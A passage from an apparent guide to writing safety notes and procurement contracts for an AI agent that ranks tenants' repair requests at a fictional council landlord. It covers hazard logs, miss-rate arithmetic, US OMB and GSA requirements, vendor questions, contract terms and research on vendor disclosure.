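For each hazard, the team records its causes, its consequences, the controls already in place, a rating, and any further action worth taking. The safety case report for the NHS's *111 Referral Standard* describes a team that recorded much the same after its SWIFT workshops. That team also discussed hazards at its regular project meetings, which is sensible because people often think of their best examples after a workshop has ended.

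The rating combines severity (the worst outcome that could realistically happen) with likelihood, which is more useful as a number of times a year than as a word like "unlikely". Many organisations put the two on a grid and colour the cells red, amber and green. The MOD's *Safety Risk Matrices* warns that a grid is coarse. Each severity band and each likelihood band usually covers a tenfold range, so one hazard can be up to 100 times worse than another in the same cell. The grid is good enough for deciding which hazards to discuss first, but the note should also give the estimated number.

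### The gas leak in full

Here is how the landlord might write up its main hazard. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent ranks a report of a gas leak as routine, and nobody responds in time |
| Causes | The tenant describes hissing or a smell of eggs but never writes "gas"; writes in another language; mentions the smell at the end of a long message about a cupboard door; forwards an old email saying the fault is fixed |
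| Consequence | Fire or explosion, which could kill the tenant and neighbours |
| Severity | Highest |
| Control 1 | The request form tells anyone who smells gas to leave and phone the gas emergency line. Owner: Customer Services Manager |
| Control 2 | Staff read the original text of every routine request within an hour and can change its rank. Owner: Head of Repairs by day, duty officer out of hours |
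| Evidence | None yet for either control. The vendor's 99% result does not show how many emergencies the agent misses |
| Remaining risk | Provisional estimate: two to ten missed emergencies of all kinds a year |
| Further action | Add a fixed rule that sends any message mentioning gas, hissing or a smell straight to a person (IT Manager, by 15 January 2027). Test the agent and the staff check on past emergencies (Head of Repairs, by 29 January 2027) |
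| Stop conditions | Any emergency that gets past both the agent and the staff check, or five that staff find in the routine queue in one month. The duty officer disables the login, and staff rank and book by hand |
| Decision | Open. The Director of Housing has not accepted this risk |

According to the MOD's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, every hazard in a log should end in either a recommendation for further action or a formal acceptance with a justification. The council is still taking action on this hazard, so the Director has no acceptance to sign.

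The estimate of two to ten comes from a short calculation:

missed emergencies = emergencies × share the agent misses × share of those that staff also miss

Suppose the agent misses 5% of the 400 emergencies, which puts 20 a year in the routine queue. If the staff check catches 90% of those, two remain:

400 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 2

But the check may not do nearly so well on these particular messages. The agent will tend to miss the emergencies that tenants describe vaguely, or bury in a long complaint about something else, and those are also the ones a tired person is likeliest to miss. If the same wording misleads both and staff catch only half, ten remain:

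400 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 10

The council therefore needs to measure how well staff spot the emergencies the agent has missed, and use that figure in the formula instead of how well they spot emergencies in general. The two figures give answers that differ by a factor of five, but a grid with a band for one to ten events a year would put both answers in the same cell.

The 5% is uncertain too. If the council tested the agent on 400 past emergencies and it missed 20, the 95% range for the true rate would be about 3% to 8%, or roughly 12 to 30 misses a year. Combining the ends of that range with the two catch rates gives about 1 to 15 missed emergencies a year. The figures also cover every kind of emergency, so the council should count gas leaks separately in case the agent misses them more often than burst pipes.

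Even the emergencies that staff catch can wait up to an hour, so the advice on the request form matters. It is the only control in the table that works before the agent reads anything. The proposed fixed rule would also help, because it does not depend on the agent's judgement either. It would still miss "rotten eggs in the kitchen" unless "eggs" were on its list.

Whether missing two emergencies a year is acceptable depends partly on how many the landlord misses now. If staff ranking requests by hand miss 12 a year, even the pessimistic estimate for the agent is a slight improvement, but if they miss one, the agent makes tenants less safe. The Duke paper recommends comparing a tool with current human decisions where applicable, and the landlord can do this by having its staff rank the same past requests as the agent.

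The threshold of five in a month also has limits. If staff catch 90% of 20 misses a year, they will find 18, or 1.5 a month on average. Assuming the misses arrive at random, a month with five or more would occur by chance only about once in four or five years, so false alarms would be rare. But if the agent's miss rate doubled, it would take more than five months on average for a month to reach the threshold. Worse, if staff stopped reading carefully, they would find fewer missed emergencies and the agent would appear to have improved.

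The council can guard against this by sometimes adding reworded old emergencies to the routine queue and being ready to withdraw them before anyone sends a contractor. If staff caught 18 out of 20, the council could rule out a catch rate of 50%, but not 75%.

### What American agencies have to write

US federal agencies must do much of this for high-impact uses. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators, human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable, a way for people to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. These requirements are stronger than the safety note in some respects and weaker in others.

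| Part of the safety note | Nearest requirement in M-25-21 |
|---|---|
| Intended and excluded uses | Purpose and expected benefit, compared with existing processes; no list of excluded uses |
| Setting and users | Training specific to the system and how people use it |
| Hazards | Potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and of not using the AI |
| Controls | Planned mitigations, human oversight, a fail-safe |
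| Evidence | Testing before deployment; a summary of the data and its fitness for the purpose |
| Remaining risk | No separate estimate |
| Stop conditions | The agency must stop a use that does not meet the practices; no performance threshold |
| Acceptance | A signature from the person accepting the risk |

The landlord should borrow two of the American requirements. The first is an independent review by someone in the organisation who did not help develop the system. The reviewer's comments go to the person accepting the risk before that person decides. The second is the right to have a person reconsider a decision, partly for fairness but also to catch mistakes, since the tenant can smell gas that the agent can't. A cheap third control would be to text tenants their request's rank and a phone number to call if they think it is wrong.

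Under the memorandum, a pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt out where possible, and the agency follows the practices as far as practicable. An agency can also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The landlord should be wary of copying the pilot exemption, because a trial on one estate might miss fewer gas leaks than a full rollout, but each missed leak would be just as dangerous to the family living with it.

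Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports what its reporters found when they asked 28 of them. Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was not complete. The Department of Energy had relabelled two Copilot products at a national laboratory as not high-impact, so the requirements no longer applied to them.

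Some gaps remained in September 2026, when the inspector general for the IRS, the US tax service, found that the agency was inconsistent in tracking data quality checks for high-impact models (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). The IRS had also not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of uses of AI (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

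### How notes go wrong

**Often there is no safety note.** For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England in early 2025. Replies from 178 of them covered 14,747 deployments of digital tools of all kinds, not only AI. Where the organisations gave enough detail, 70.1% of deployments had no documented safety case under either clinical safety standard, and 17.3% had safety cases under both.

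These figures are rough because organisations disagreed about what to count. One NHS trust reported three tools and another 1,115. Some may also have had documents they could not find. But the free-text answers suggest much of the gap is real. One organisation wrote that the manufacturer's safety case was "not requested as part of the IT procurement process", on the grounds that suppliers should provide it by default.

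A shortage of people explains part of it. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* summarises a follow-up study, which found that organisations had the equivalent of about one full-time safety officer each on average, usually split among people with other jobs. With an average of about 83 tools per organisation, that leaves less than three working days a year for each tool, which is another reason to keep most notes short. Thirteen organisations did report safety cases for every tool, including a trust with 50 tools.

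It is less clear how much harm the missing documents cause. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems that have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that software faults can stay hidden for a long time. A coding error in one version of QRISK2, which estimates a patient's risk of heart disease, affected at least 260,000 people over seven years before anyone acted on it. That is a good reason not to treat a lack of reported problems as proof of safety, but neither study measured whether organisations with more safety cases harmed fewer patients.

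**Copied text can make a note look complete.** Oskrochi and colleagues did not grade the safety cases, but they warn that some are barely adapted templates or were taken from another organisation without being changed to fit local conditions. A vendor's text might read: "The system achieves high accuracy. Users should review all outputs." The landlord would then have to review every output, but the text doesn't specify who would do this or how long it would take. A reviewer can check for copied text by crossing out every sentence that would be equally true at another council. If the note doesn't describe the landlord's night staffing, tenants or booking limits, somebody needs to start again with the people who do the work.

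**Hazards without owners tend to stay open.** Each control needs a named post responsible for it, and each unfinished action also needs a date. "Staff will monitor performance" does not give anyone a task. The Duke paper recommends reassigning these responsibilities whenever someone changes jobs. Very senior owners can also be a problem. In the NHS follow-up study, 11 organisations made clinical safety part of a senior leader's role, and the researchers point out that such leaders have the least time for it.

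Somebody also has to notice when a hazard turns into an incident. Patients often can't tell that a hospital used AI, and tenants will have the same difficulty, so their complaints may not mention it. Duke Health's ordinary incident form has an AI flag that brings in a specialist reviewer and the tool's two owners. The landlord could add a box to its complaints form for staff to tick whenever the agent handled the request. The form should also cover near misses, such as a gas leak that a reviewer found in the routine queue.

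**"Human in the loop" may describe someone who cannot intervene.** The phrase means a person checks the system's output or approves its actions. Joyce and colleagues call this "not foolproof" because people come to rely on a system that is usually right and stop examining its output critically. The landlord's routine queue is a severe case. With 20 missed emergencies among roughly 39,600 routine requests, reviewers would read about 2,000 messages for each emergency. If six people shared the work, each would see an emergency about three times a year.

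For this control to work, reviewers need enough time, the right information and the authority to act. At 30 seconds a message, the landlord's reviewers need nearly an hour a day in total, but requests do not arrive evenly. On a freezing night, 60 might arrive within an hour, which would take one person half an hour to review while the phone was also ringing. Reviewers need to see the tenant's own words and photos, and to be able to change a rank without asking permission. If the agent has already booked a visit, they also need a way to bring it forward.

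The note should therefore describe the check in enough detail for someone to see whether it can be done. "A human reviews all outputs" is too vague. "The duty officer reads each routine request in full within an hour and can send a gas engineer at once" is better, because the Director of Housing could find out whether it is true by sitting beside the duty officer for an evening.

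## What to ask a vendor for and how to put it in the contract

The invented landlord's safety note contains almost no evidence about the repairs agent, and the register entry still lacks the name of the underlying model. The landlord can produce some of the missing evidence by testing the agent. It depends on the vendor for the rest, and will probably get the best answers before it signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

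### Who knows what

Several companies usually contribute to one AI product. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government*, a summary of US memorandum M-25-22, mentions data labellers, model developers, infrastructure providers, system integrators and AI service providers. Most buyers need to distinguish only four roles, and one company may fill more than one.

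| Role | In the repairs example | What it can tell the landlord | What it usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the language model | How it trained and tested the model; known weaknesses; when it will retire a version | That anyone uses the model to rank gas leaks |
| Product vendor | Built the agent and sells it | The agent's other components; tests on repair requests; failures at other customers | Details of the model's training; the developer's plans |
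| Integrator | Connects the agent to the booking software | What the login can do; what happens when a connection fails | How the model reacts to unusual messages |
| Deployer | The landlord | Which past requests were emergencies; tenants' languages; night staffing | Whatever the other three haven't disclosed |

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum on buying language models, says agencies will generally get more information from sources closer to the original developer. A reseller can pass on only what the developer chooses to share. This advice holds for facts about the model, but the developer is a poor source on repairs because only the landlord has its tenants' messages and a record of what contractors found when they arrived. A vendor that hasn't tested the agent on those messages is guessing how well it will work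 for that landlord.

The integrator is easy to forget, especially if the council's own IT team does the integration. If the booking software rejects a booking from the agent because the contractor's code has changed, the agent's vendor and the booking company may each blame the other's product. The landlord should get both to agree in writing who detects a failed booking and who tells the duty officer.

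Vendors also need information from their own suppliers. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) advises contractors to put the same documentation duties they owe the government into their contracts with model developers. The landlord should ask whether its vendor has done this, because the vendor can't reliably report a new model version if the developer has no duty to tell the vendor about it.

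### What the standard documents can tell a buyer

OMB's memorandum has a useful short list to start with. US agencies buying a language model must ask for an acceptable use policy, the model, system or data cards, user resources such as tutorials, and a way to send feedback. They must also ask for information about language models built into other software, which would cover the complaints button in the landlord's housing database.

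The memorandum is meant to check that models are truthful and politically neutral, so an agency could collect everything on the list and still know little about safety. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, also criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Most of the documents a buyer will see have the same weakness.

The acceptable use policy is worth reading first because it can rule out the planned use. The model developer normally writes it, and it binds the vendor's customers if the vendor passes it on. If the policy forbade using the model for emergencies without human review, the landlord's staff check would be a condition of using the product as well as a control in the safety note.

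A model card describes a model and usually summarises its training, known risks and scores on standard tests. A system card describes a model together with the safeguards around it, and a data card describes a dataset. OMB notes that few vendors produce all three. The landlord might learn from a model card that the model is weaker in some of its tenants' languages, but not how the repairs agent behaves, because the vendor has added its own instructions, filters and software. A system card can also mislead a buyer if it describes the developer's own chatbot, which may use the same model with quite different safeguards.

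The GovAI Coalition, a group made up mainly of American state and local governments, publishes the AI FactSheet, a form for vendors to complete. Its 23 questions cover subjects such as the system's purpose, training data, test results, bias and the conditions in which it performs badly. The form covers the product on sale, unlike a model card, and the buyer chooses the questions, so a council can compare vendors' answers side by side. A vendor that has already completed one for another customer can reuse it with little extra work. But vendors can still give inadequate answers, and the questions are too general to cover specific risks such as gas leaks.

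The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must include:

- the intended purpose, the level of accuracy to expect and how the provider measured it
- foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could create risks
- the human oversight measures
- the maintenance the system needs, including software updates
- where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs

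The section on human oversight may be the most useful to a buyer because it should show which controls the provider expects the deployer to operate. A British landlord has no right to this document under the Act, but it can send the vendor the list and ask for the same information.

Article 53 of the Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document them for companies that build systems on them. The documentation covers the tasks the model can do, acceptable uses, the format and maximum size of inputs, and the type and origin of the training data. Trade secrets are protected, and many open-source models are exempt. The developer owes this documentation to the vendor, not the landlord, so the landlord should ask whether the vendor has it and which parts it can share. A vendor that has never looked for it probably chose its model without much investigation.

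Security certificates cover how a vendor protects information, but not how well its agent works. A SOC 2 Type II report gives an auditor's findings on whether a company's controls over customer data worked during a stated period, and ISO/IEC 27001 certification concerns how a company manages information security. Both are useful because the agent will handle tenants' addresses and health details. But the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) warns buyers not to rely on certificates and standard questionnaires alone, since the product may later prove biased or perform worse. A vendor could keep every tenant's address secure and still sell an agent that ranks gas leaks as routine. The buyer should also check that the certificate is the vendor's own, because some vendors send their cloud host's instead.

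### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets, software and outside services in a system, with the version and origin of each. It extends the software bill of materials, which is more than ten years old and helps security teams check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces the extension to 2023, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA argued that AI is software, so models and their data belong in the same lists.

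In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum set of 50 elements in seven groups. One group describes the list itself, and the others cover the whole system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security, and performance indicators. The set is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests it could help organisations meet some duties under the EU AI Act.

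The landlord would use only a few of the 50. The most useful are the system's components, each model's producer and version, its known limitations, and the map of where data goes. Suppose the map shows that messages in Polish pass through a separate translation service before reaching the language model. Tests on English messages would not check that service, which might turn "it smells of gas" into "there is a bad smell". The landlord would know to test some requests in Polish and to ask who runs the service.

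A vendor could fill in all 50 elements without stating how many emergencies its agent misses, because the operational indicators are things like uptime and response time. The working group also considered an element for how much a system can decide by itself, but left it out for now. Mike Anderson of the security company Netskope argues in SC Media UK's *What Is An AI Bill Of Materials?* that a list for agents should include the data they access and the authority they have. The landlord's register already has fields for this, so the landlord doesn't need to wait for the G7.

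The two main formats for the list are SPDX and CycloneDX. Software can read either one and compare the list with databases of known flaws. A council without such software should also ask for a spreadsheet, or the list will probably go unread.

A laboratory at Johns Hopkins University has tested how much these lists help. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, describe three pilots. In the first, the team designed a very thorough list with ten categories and found three limits:

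- Completing the list did not mean that anyone understood the model's security.
- Many entries depended on statements by the model's publisher that nobody could verify.
- Filling in the list by hand took too much work to continue for large numbers of models.

In the second pilot, the team completed the list for Meta's Llama 3.3 models and applied it to the laboratory's own AI platform. Many questions required information that the publisher had never released or that nobody could verify. The team concluded that a list of ingredients doesn't show how those ingredients combine to create a weakness. It recommended accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer and separating questions for developers from questions for deployers.

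The third pilot replaced much of the form with automatic checks on the model's files. The team tested the checks on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The software blocked a file in a format that can hide harmful code. It also rejected a file in which the team had changed one byte, because the file no longer matched its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint.

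These checks produce much better evidence than a publisher's statement, but they need the model's files. If the landlord's vendor rents its model over the internet, as many do, neither the vendor nor the landlord can run them. The checks also don't cover the rest of the system, including the agent's permission to book contractors. One laboratory ran the pilots, using models that anyone can download. A buyer of a closed model will probably find even more entries it can't verify.

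In October 2025 the team also compared its own fields with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6. SPDX had places for much of the information on a model's identity and evaluation, but CycloneDX matched very few of the fields. For the landlord, getting a list at all matters more than which format it uses. The landlord could use a list to find every system that depends on a withdrawn model and to choose better tests, but not to show that the agent is safe.

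### Ten questions about the repairs agent

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide has more than 50 questions for buyers and vendors, many with several parts. It recommends that small organisations concentrate on the basic ones, which is sensible because a vendor is likely to answer a long questionnaire with standard text. Nathanson and colleagues recommend that each question come with the reason for asking it, an example of a good answer, and what the reviewer should do next.

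Here are ten questions for the landlord's vendor, with the ones most likely to change the decision first. The answers are invented.

| Question | An answer that would satisfy | An answer that should worry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How many real emergencies did the agent miss in your latest test? | "Nine of 450, on requests from three landlords, using the version you would get. Here are the nine." | "It's 99% accurate." |
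| 2. Which models does it use, and who can change them? | The developer, name and dated version of each; only the vendor can switch, and it gives notice | "We always use the best model available." |
| 3. Can we test it on our own past requests before we sign? | Yes, on the same version, with booking switched off and no limit on what we try | "You can use our demonstration with sample data." |
| 4. What do you assume our staff will do? | "Someone reads every routine request within an hour. Don't use it for ranking without that." | "The customer is responsible for all decisions." |
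| 5. What happens to a request that the agent can't process? | It goes to a person, with an alert; the vendor disconnects the model and shows us | "We guarantee 99.9% uptime." |
| 6. What could a tenant's message make the agent do? | Limits set outside the model, plus test results that include attacks that worked | "We've told it to ignore malicious instructions." |
| 7. What has gone wrong for other customers? | Specific incidents, with causes and fixes | "Nothing." |
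| 8. What do the logs record, and can we export them? | The original message, model version, rank, action and any staff change; we can export them at any time | "Our support team can look into individual cases." |
| 9. Who receives tenants' messages, and does anyone train models on them? | Named companies and how long each keeps the data; no training without our written consent | "We take privacy very seriously." |
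| 10. What happens if the developer withdraws the model, or we leave? | A second model that the vendor has already tested; our data back in a usable format | "That's very unlikely." |

The first question asks for counts because a percentage doesn't show how many cases the vendor tested. If the vendor tested 50 emergencies and the agent missed none, the true miss rate could still be about 6%, or more than 20 missed emergencies a year for this landlord. Nine misses in 450 looks worse but gives a more precise estimate. At that rate, the agent would miss about eight emergencies a year before the staff check, assuming the landlord's tenants write like those in the test.

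The fourth question is for the safety note. If the vendor tested the system on the assumption that a person would read every routine request, the landlord needs to know before it cuts the night shift. The worrying answer might be legally correct, but it doesn't help anyone decide how many staff to put on duty.

A vendor with a new product could plausibly answer "nothing" to the seventh question, but if the product has handled hundreds of thousands of requests, that answer more likely means that nobody keeps a record. The landlord can ask the vendor to name two existing customers, then ask those customers' repairs staff the same question.

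Some vendors will have to ask the model developer to answer the second and tenth questions. They should be able to name the person they asked and give the date. The landlord should record "the developer won't disclose this" separately from "the vendor hasn't replied", since it can chase only the missing reply.

### Turning the answers into contract terms

A salesperson's answer may have no legal force, particularly if a clause in the contract replaces everything the two sides said before signing. The landlord should get the ten answers in writing, attach them to the contract, and require the vendor to correct any that stop being true.

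The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide includes sample wording for 17 commercial terms. Its contributors work for hospitals, insurers and the companies that sell to them, so the terms reflect more than one side's interests. The guide has no data on how often vendors accept them. The table shows how the landlord might adapt seven of the terms, and a lawyer should write the final version.

| Term | What the guide suggests | What to add for the repairs agent |
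|---|---|---|
| Model changes | 30 days' notice of planned updates; the buyer can delay or reject them; the vendor helps to restore the old version | Notice of any change to the models, their instructions or their filters |
| Test access | The vendor puts each update in a test environment before live use | Permission to try to make the agent fail |
| Incident notice | Two hours for critical incidents, 24 hours for others | A missed gas leak at any customer counts as critical |
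| Logs | Full audit logs, and help from the vendor in investigations | The items in question 8, for every request |
| Audit | A right to inspect with 30 days' notice; the vendor fixes faults within 30 days | Relevant records within a day of a serious incident |
| Subcontractors | A list of all AI suppliers, notice of changes, and the same security duties for each | The vendor passes on a model developer's notices within two working days |
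| Exit | Data back within 30 days, up to 40 hours of help, and proof of deletion | Logs and a list of unfinished bookings |

**The contract's notice requirement has to cover improvements too.** The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US agencies, introduced a contract clause for language models on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a contractor has seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or worsens performance. A vendor that believes its new model is better therefore has nothing to report. But a model can be better on average and worse at recognising vague descriptions of gas leaks, and the landlord wouldn't know to test for this.

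The right to reject an update may also be hard to obtain, because many vendors run one version for all their customers and a model developer can switch an old version off. A more realistic term would let the landlord suspend the agent, and stop paying for it, until the new version passes a test. The final GSA clause lets the government suspend a model at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem.

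**The landlord's contract should limit the share of emergencies that the agent may miss.** The guide's sample wording guarantees a minimum accuracy instead, and leaves the parties to choose the number and the method, but an agent can have high overall accuracy and still miss emergencies. The landlord should keep the test messages from the vendor, which could otherwise adjust the agent to pass.

The sample also guarantees 99.9% uptime, measured monthly and excluding scheduled maintenance. That allows about 43 minutes of unplanned downtime in a 30-day month, which could all come on one freezing night. The landlord needs an alert within minutes more than it needs a higher uptime guarantee, because staff can rank requests by hand once they know the agent has stopped.

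**Sample wording can favour the vendor.** One of the guide's examples lets a customer move from a pilot to live use only with the vendor's written approval. The landlord would want to make that decision itself. Another treats security assessments and performance benchmarks as confidential, which might stop the landlord from warning a neighbouring council about a fault it had found. A third forbids attempts to extract the AI model, and a vendor could use it to object to legitimate adversarial testing. The landlord can solve the last two problems with an exception for safety tests and their results.

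The liability cap also needs attention. The guide cautions against inappropriately capping damages for harm to patients, yet its sample wording lifts the cap only for data breaches, intellectual property infringement, privacy violations, and gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so the cap would still cover ordinary negligence that injures someone. British law prevents a business from limiting its liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence, but a tenant or council would still have to prove the negligence, which is another reason to insist on good logs.

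**A vendor can't always pass its duties down the supply chain.** The GSA clause requires contractors to pass its terms to subcontractors that handle government data. During the consultation, Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". PSC (2026), a trade association for US government contractors, objected to an earlier draft as unworkable for developers of open-weight models. The objection makes sense because a vendor can download such a model and run it on its own servers without the developer seeing a tenant's message or signing a contract with anyone.

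If the landlord's vendor did this, it could not get promises from the developer, but it would control the version and could run file checks like those in the third Johns Hopkins pilot. If the vendor rented the model instead, messages would go to another company, and the landlord would need that company to accept duties on security and data use.

**The signed contract should override online terms.** Staff may have to click "I agree" to online terms when they first log in, and those terms may let the vendor change the product at any time. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the federal clause takes precedence over conflicting click-through terms. The landlord's contract needs a similar sentence.

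**The contract needs to set consequences for broken promises.** OMB tells agencies to identify relevant disclosure requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a problem. The landlord could give the same status to three breaches: changing the model without notice, hiding a missed emergency, and losing the logs. For lesser failures, the guide suggests service credits (discounts on the bill). Compensation for the cost of shutting a system down may be limited. GSA capped a contractor's liability for those costs, after a termination for cause, at 25% of the affected order. Under such a rule, a buyer with a £60,000 order could recover at most £15,000 of these costs.

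A council landlord has far less bargaining power than the US government, and even GSA changed its clause after receiving more than 75 comments. If the landlord can win only three terms, it should choose notice of model changes, permission to test, and access to logs, because without them it couldn't tell whether the agent had become worse. It could also buy jointly with other landlords, or award marks for disclosure when it compares bids, which OMB allows agencies to do if they announce it in advance.

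For existing contracts, the natural time to ask is renewal. OMB tells agencies to add its requirements to current contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The landlord should do the same with its housing database contract, whose vendor added an AI feature that nobody at the council had asked for.

### When the vendor refuses

Vendors have some good reasons to withhold information. A competitor could copy the instructions a vendor gives its model, and an attacker could use a description of the vendor's filters to get around them. An incident report might reveal another customer's confidential information. Lawyers also worry that a tenant's solicitor will quote an honest answer about missed emergencies in court.

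The landlord can avoid many arguments about trade secrets by asking how the agent behaves instead of how it works. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), where possible. The landlord couldn't do much with the weights anyway. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA's June draft included an exception for trade secrets in its documentation duties. Any such exception in the landlord's contract should be narrow, or the vendor could use it to withhold the test results.

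| Reason for refusing | A workable compromise |
|---|---|
| The model's name would help competitors | The vendor tells the landlord in confidence, and the register hides that field from most staff |
| The full test contains valuable data | An independent specialist reads it and reports the number of missed emergencies, the version and the main weaknesses |
| Details of a flaw would help attackers | One named security manager sees them; the safety note records how serious the flaw is and what protects tenants meanwhile |
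| The incident happened at another customer | The vendor removes the customer's name and describes the cause, the harm and the fix |
| An answer could create legal liability | The vendor states what it knew on a given date and promises to correct it, without guaranteeing future results |
| The model developer won't tell the vendor | The vendor provides the refusal in writing, and the landlord runs its own test where it can |

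Vendors can make most of these disclosures under a confidentiality agreement, but a British council can't promise complete secrecy because freedom of information law protects only some of the commercial information a vendor marks "confidential". The two sides should agree beforehand which items are sensitive, why, and for how long.

The agreement also has to let everyone who needs the vendor's disclosures read them, including the author of the safety note, the manager who accepts the risk, and any auditor or regulator. Operators may not need the vendor's test report, but they do need to know how its findings affect their work. For example, if the vendor discloses in confidence that the agent sometimes ignores the second half of a long message, the duty officer has to be told the same day.

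## Judging what the vendor has disclosed and filling the gaps

Once the vendor's answers arrive, the fictional landlord has to decide how much to rely on them. The best evidence on what vendors typically disclose comes from the AI FactSheet, a 23-question form from the GovAI Coalition that more than 300 public bodies use. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have checked what vendors write in it.

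### What vendors write in FactSheets

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 completed FactSheets for AI systems on sale to American local governments. Two of the researchers scored the answers separately, then settled their differences. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, in which 1 means little or no relevant information, 2 some, and 3 substantive detail. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

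Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score for training data, and 21 gave no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a performance measure without giving a figure for it. No sheet got the top score for performance, which required the vendor to explain how it tested the system, who did the testing and when it tests again.

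The vendors that did give results usually described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". None of them used a public dataset, so a buyer couldn't compare one product's score with another's. Some vendors left the governance answer blank or gave a broken link.

Most of these answers are still useful if the buyer follows them up. The answers on the left are from the study, and the questions are ones a buyer could ask next.

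| What the vendor wrote | What is missing | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | The test cases, and who judged the answers | Can we see the cases, including the 10% it got wrong? |
| Trained on "tens of thousands of images" | Where the images came from and what they show | Which places and years do they cover? |
| "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time" | Whether the reports were any good | How many errors did people find in reports written each way? |
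| Manages bias through "a mandatory human review process" | Who reviews, and what they look for | How many results did reviewers change last month? |
| Poor results "totally depend on the use case" | Any result for the buyer's own use | Here are 20 of our cases. What does it do with them? |

Kuehnert and colleagues think vendors and buyers want different things from the form, and they don't accuse vendors of bad faith. The Coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertisements. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet. Vendors also expect competitors to use freedom of information requests to get anything vendors send to a public body. Many vendors build on another company's model, so they don't know how it was trained.

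Buyers are partly responsible too. One city finance specialist the researchers spoke to said they didn't care how a product worked, only how it solved the problem. The Coalition's review mostly checks whether a vendor has completed the form, not whether the answers are accurate, so a vendor can pass with only "high accuracy" in the performance box.

The researchers conclude that a FactSheet works better as a way to start a conversation than as an assessment. They advise the Coalition not to certify a product's quality based on its FactSheet alone, and local governments to add independent audits, trial runs or tests of their own. They also suggest that governments share how the products they bought have performed.

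There is less evidence for the second half of that conclusion. Several interviewees described conversations that led to better answers, including a privacy specialist whose vendor was more open because it "felt safe in the relationship". But the researchers did not score what vendors disclosed in follow-up conversations, so nobody knows how much more a typical buyer would learn.

It is also hard to know how typical these 39 sheets are. Their vendors chose to deal with a group that asks for disclosure, so they may be more open than most. But a vendor has to complete a FactSheet to join the Coalition, so some may have written only the minimum. Applying the rubric also took judgement because it wasn't designed for this form. Still, the finding that 21 sheets contained no performance results hardly depends on how strictly they were scored.

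### How much buyers rely on the vendor's word

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance, published their fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Some accounts of it mention 196 firms and others about 100 because they count different groups. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents.

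Other companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Across all systems, the share rose only from 33% to 39%. The regulators caution that the survey's respondents and scope changed between years, which may account for part of the increase.

凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that 81% of these firms rely mainly on the vendor's assurances, while 24% say they understand the bought systems in depth. The figures total more than 100%, so some firms must have given both answers. The answers are self-reported, and a regulated firm has some reason to overstate how well it understands its systems, so the true share could be lower than 24%.

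Relying on a vendor's assurance is reasonable for a meeting transcriber but harder to defend for a system that can act. In the full survey, 46% of firms had agents that carry out actions within fixed rules, as the repairs agent would when it books a contractor. DIGIT reports that 34% of the firms named limited transparency as a major constraint on using other companies' AI.

Firms were also much more likely to have written policies than to check their systems afterwards. In the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. A firm that doesn't monitor a system may not notice when an update makes the vendor's assurance outdated.

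### What model and agent developers disclose

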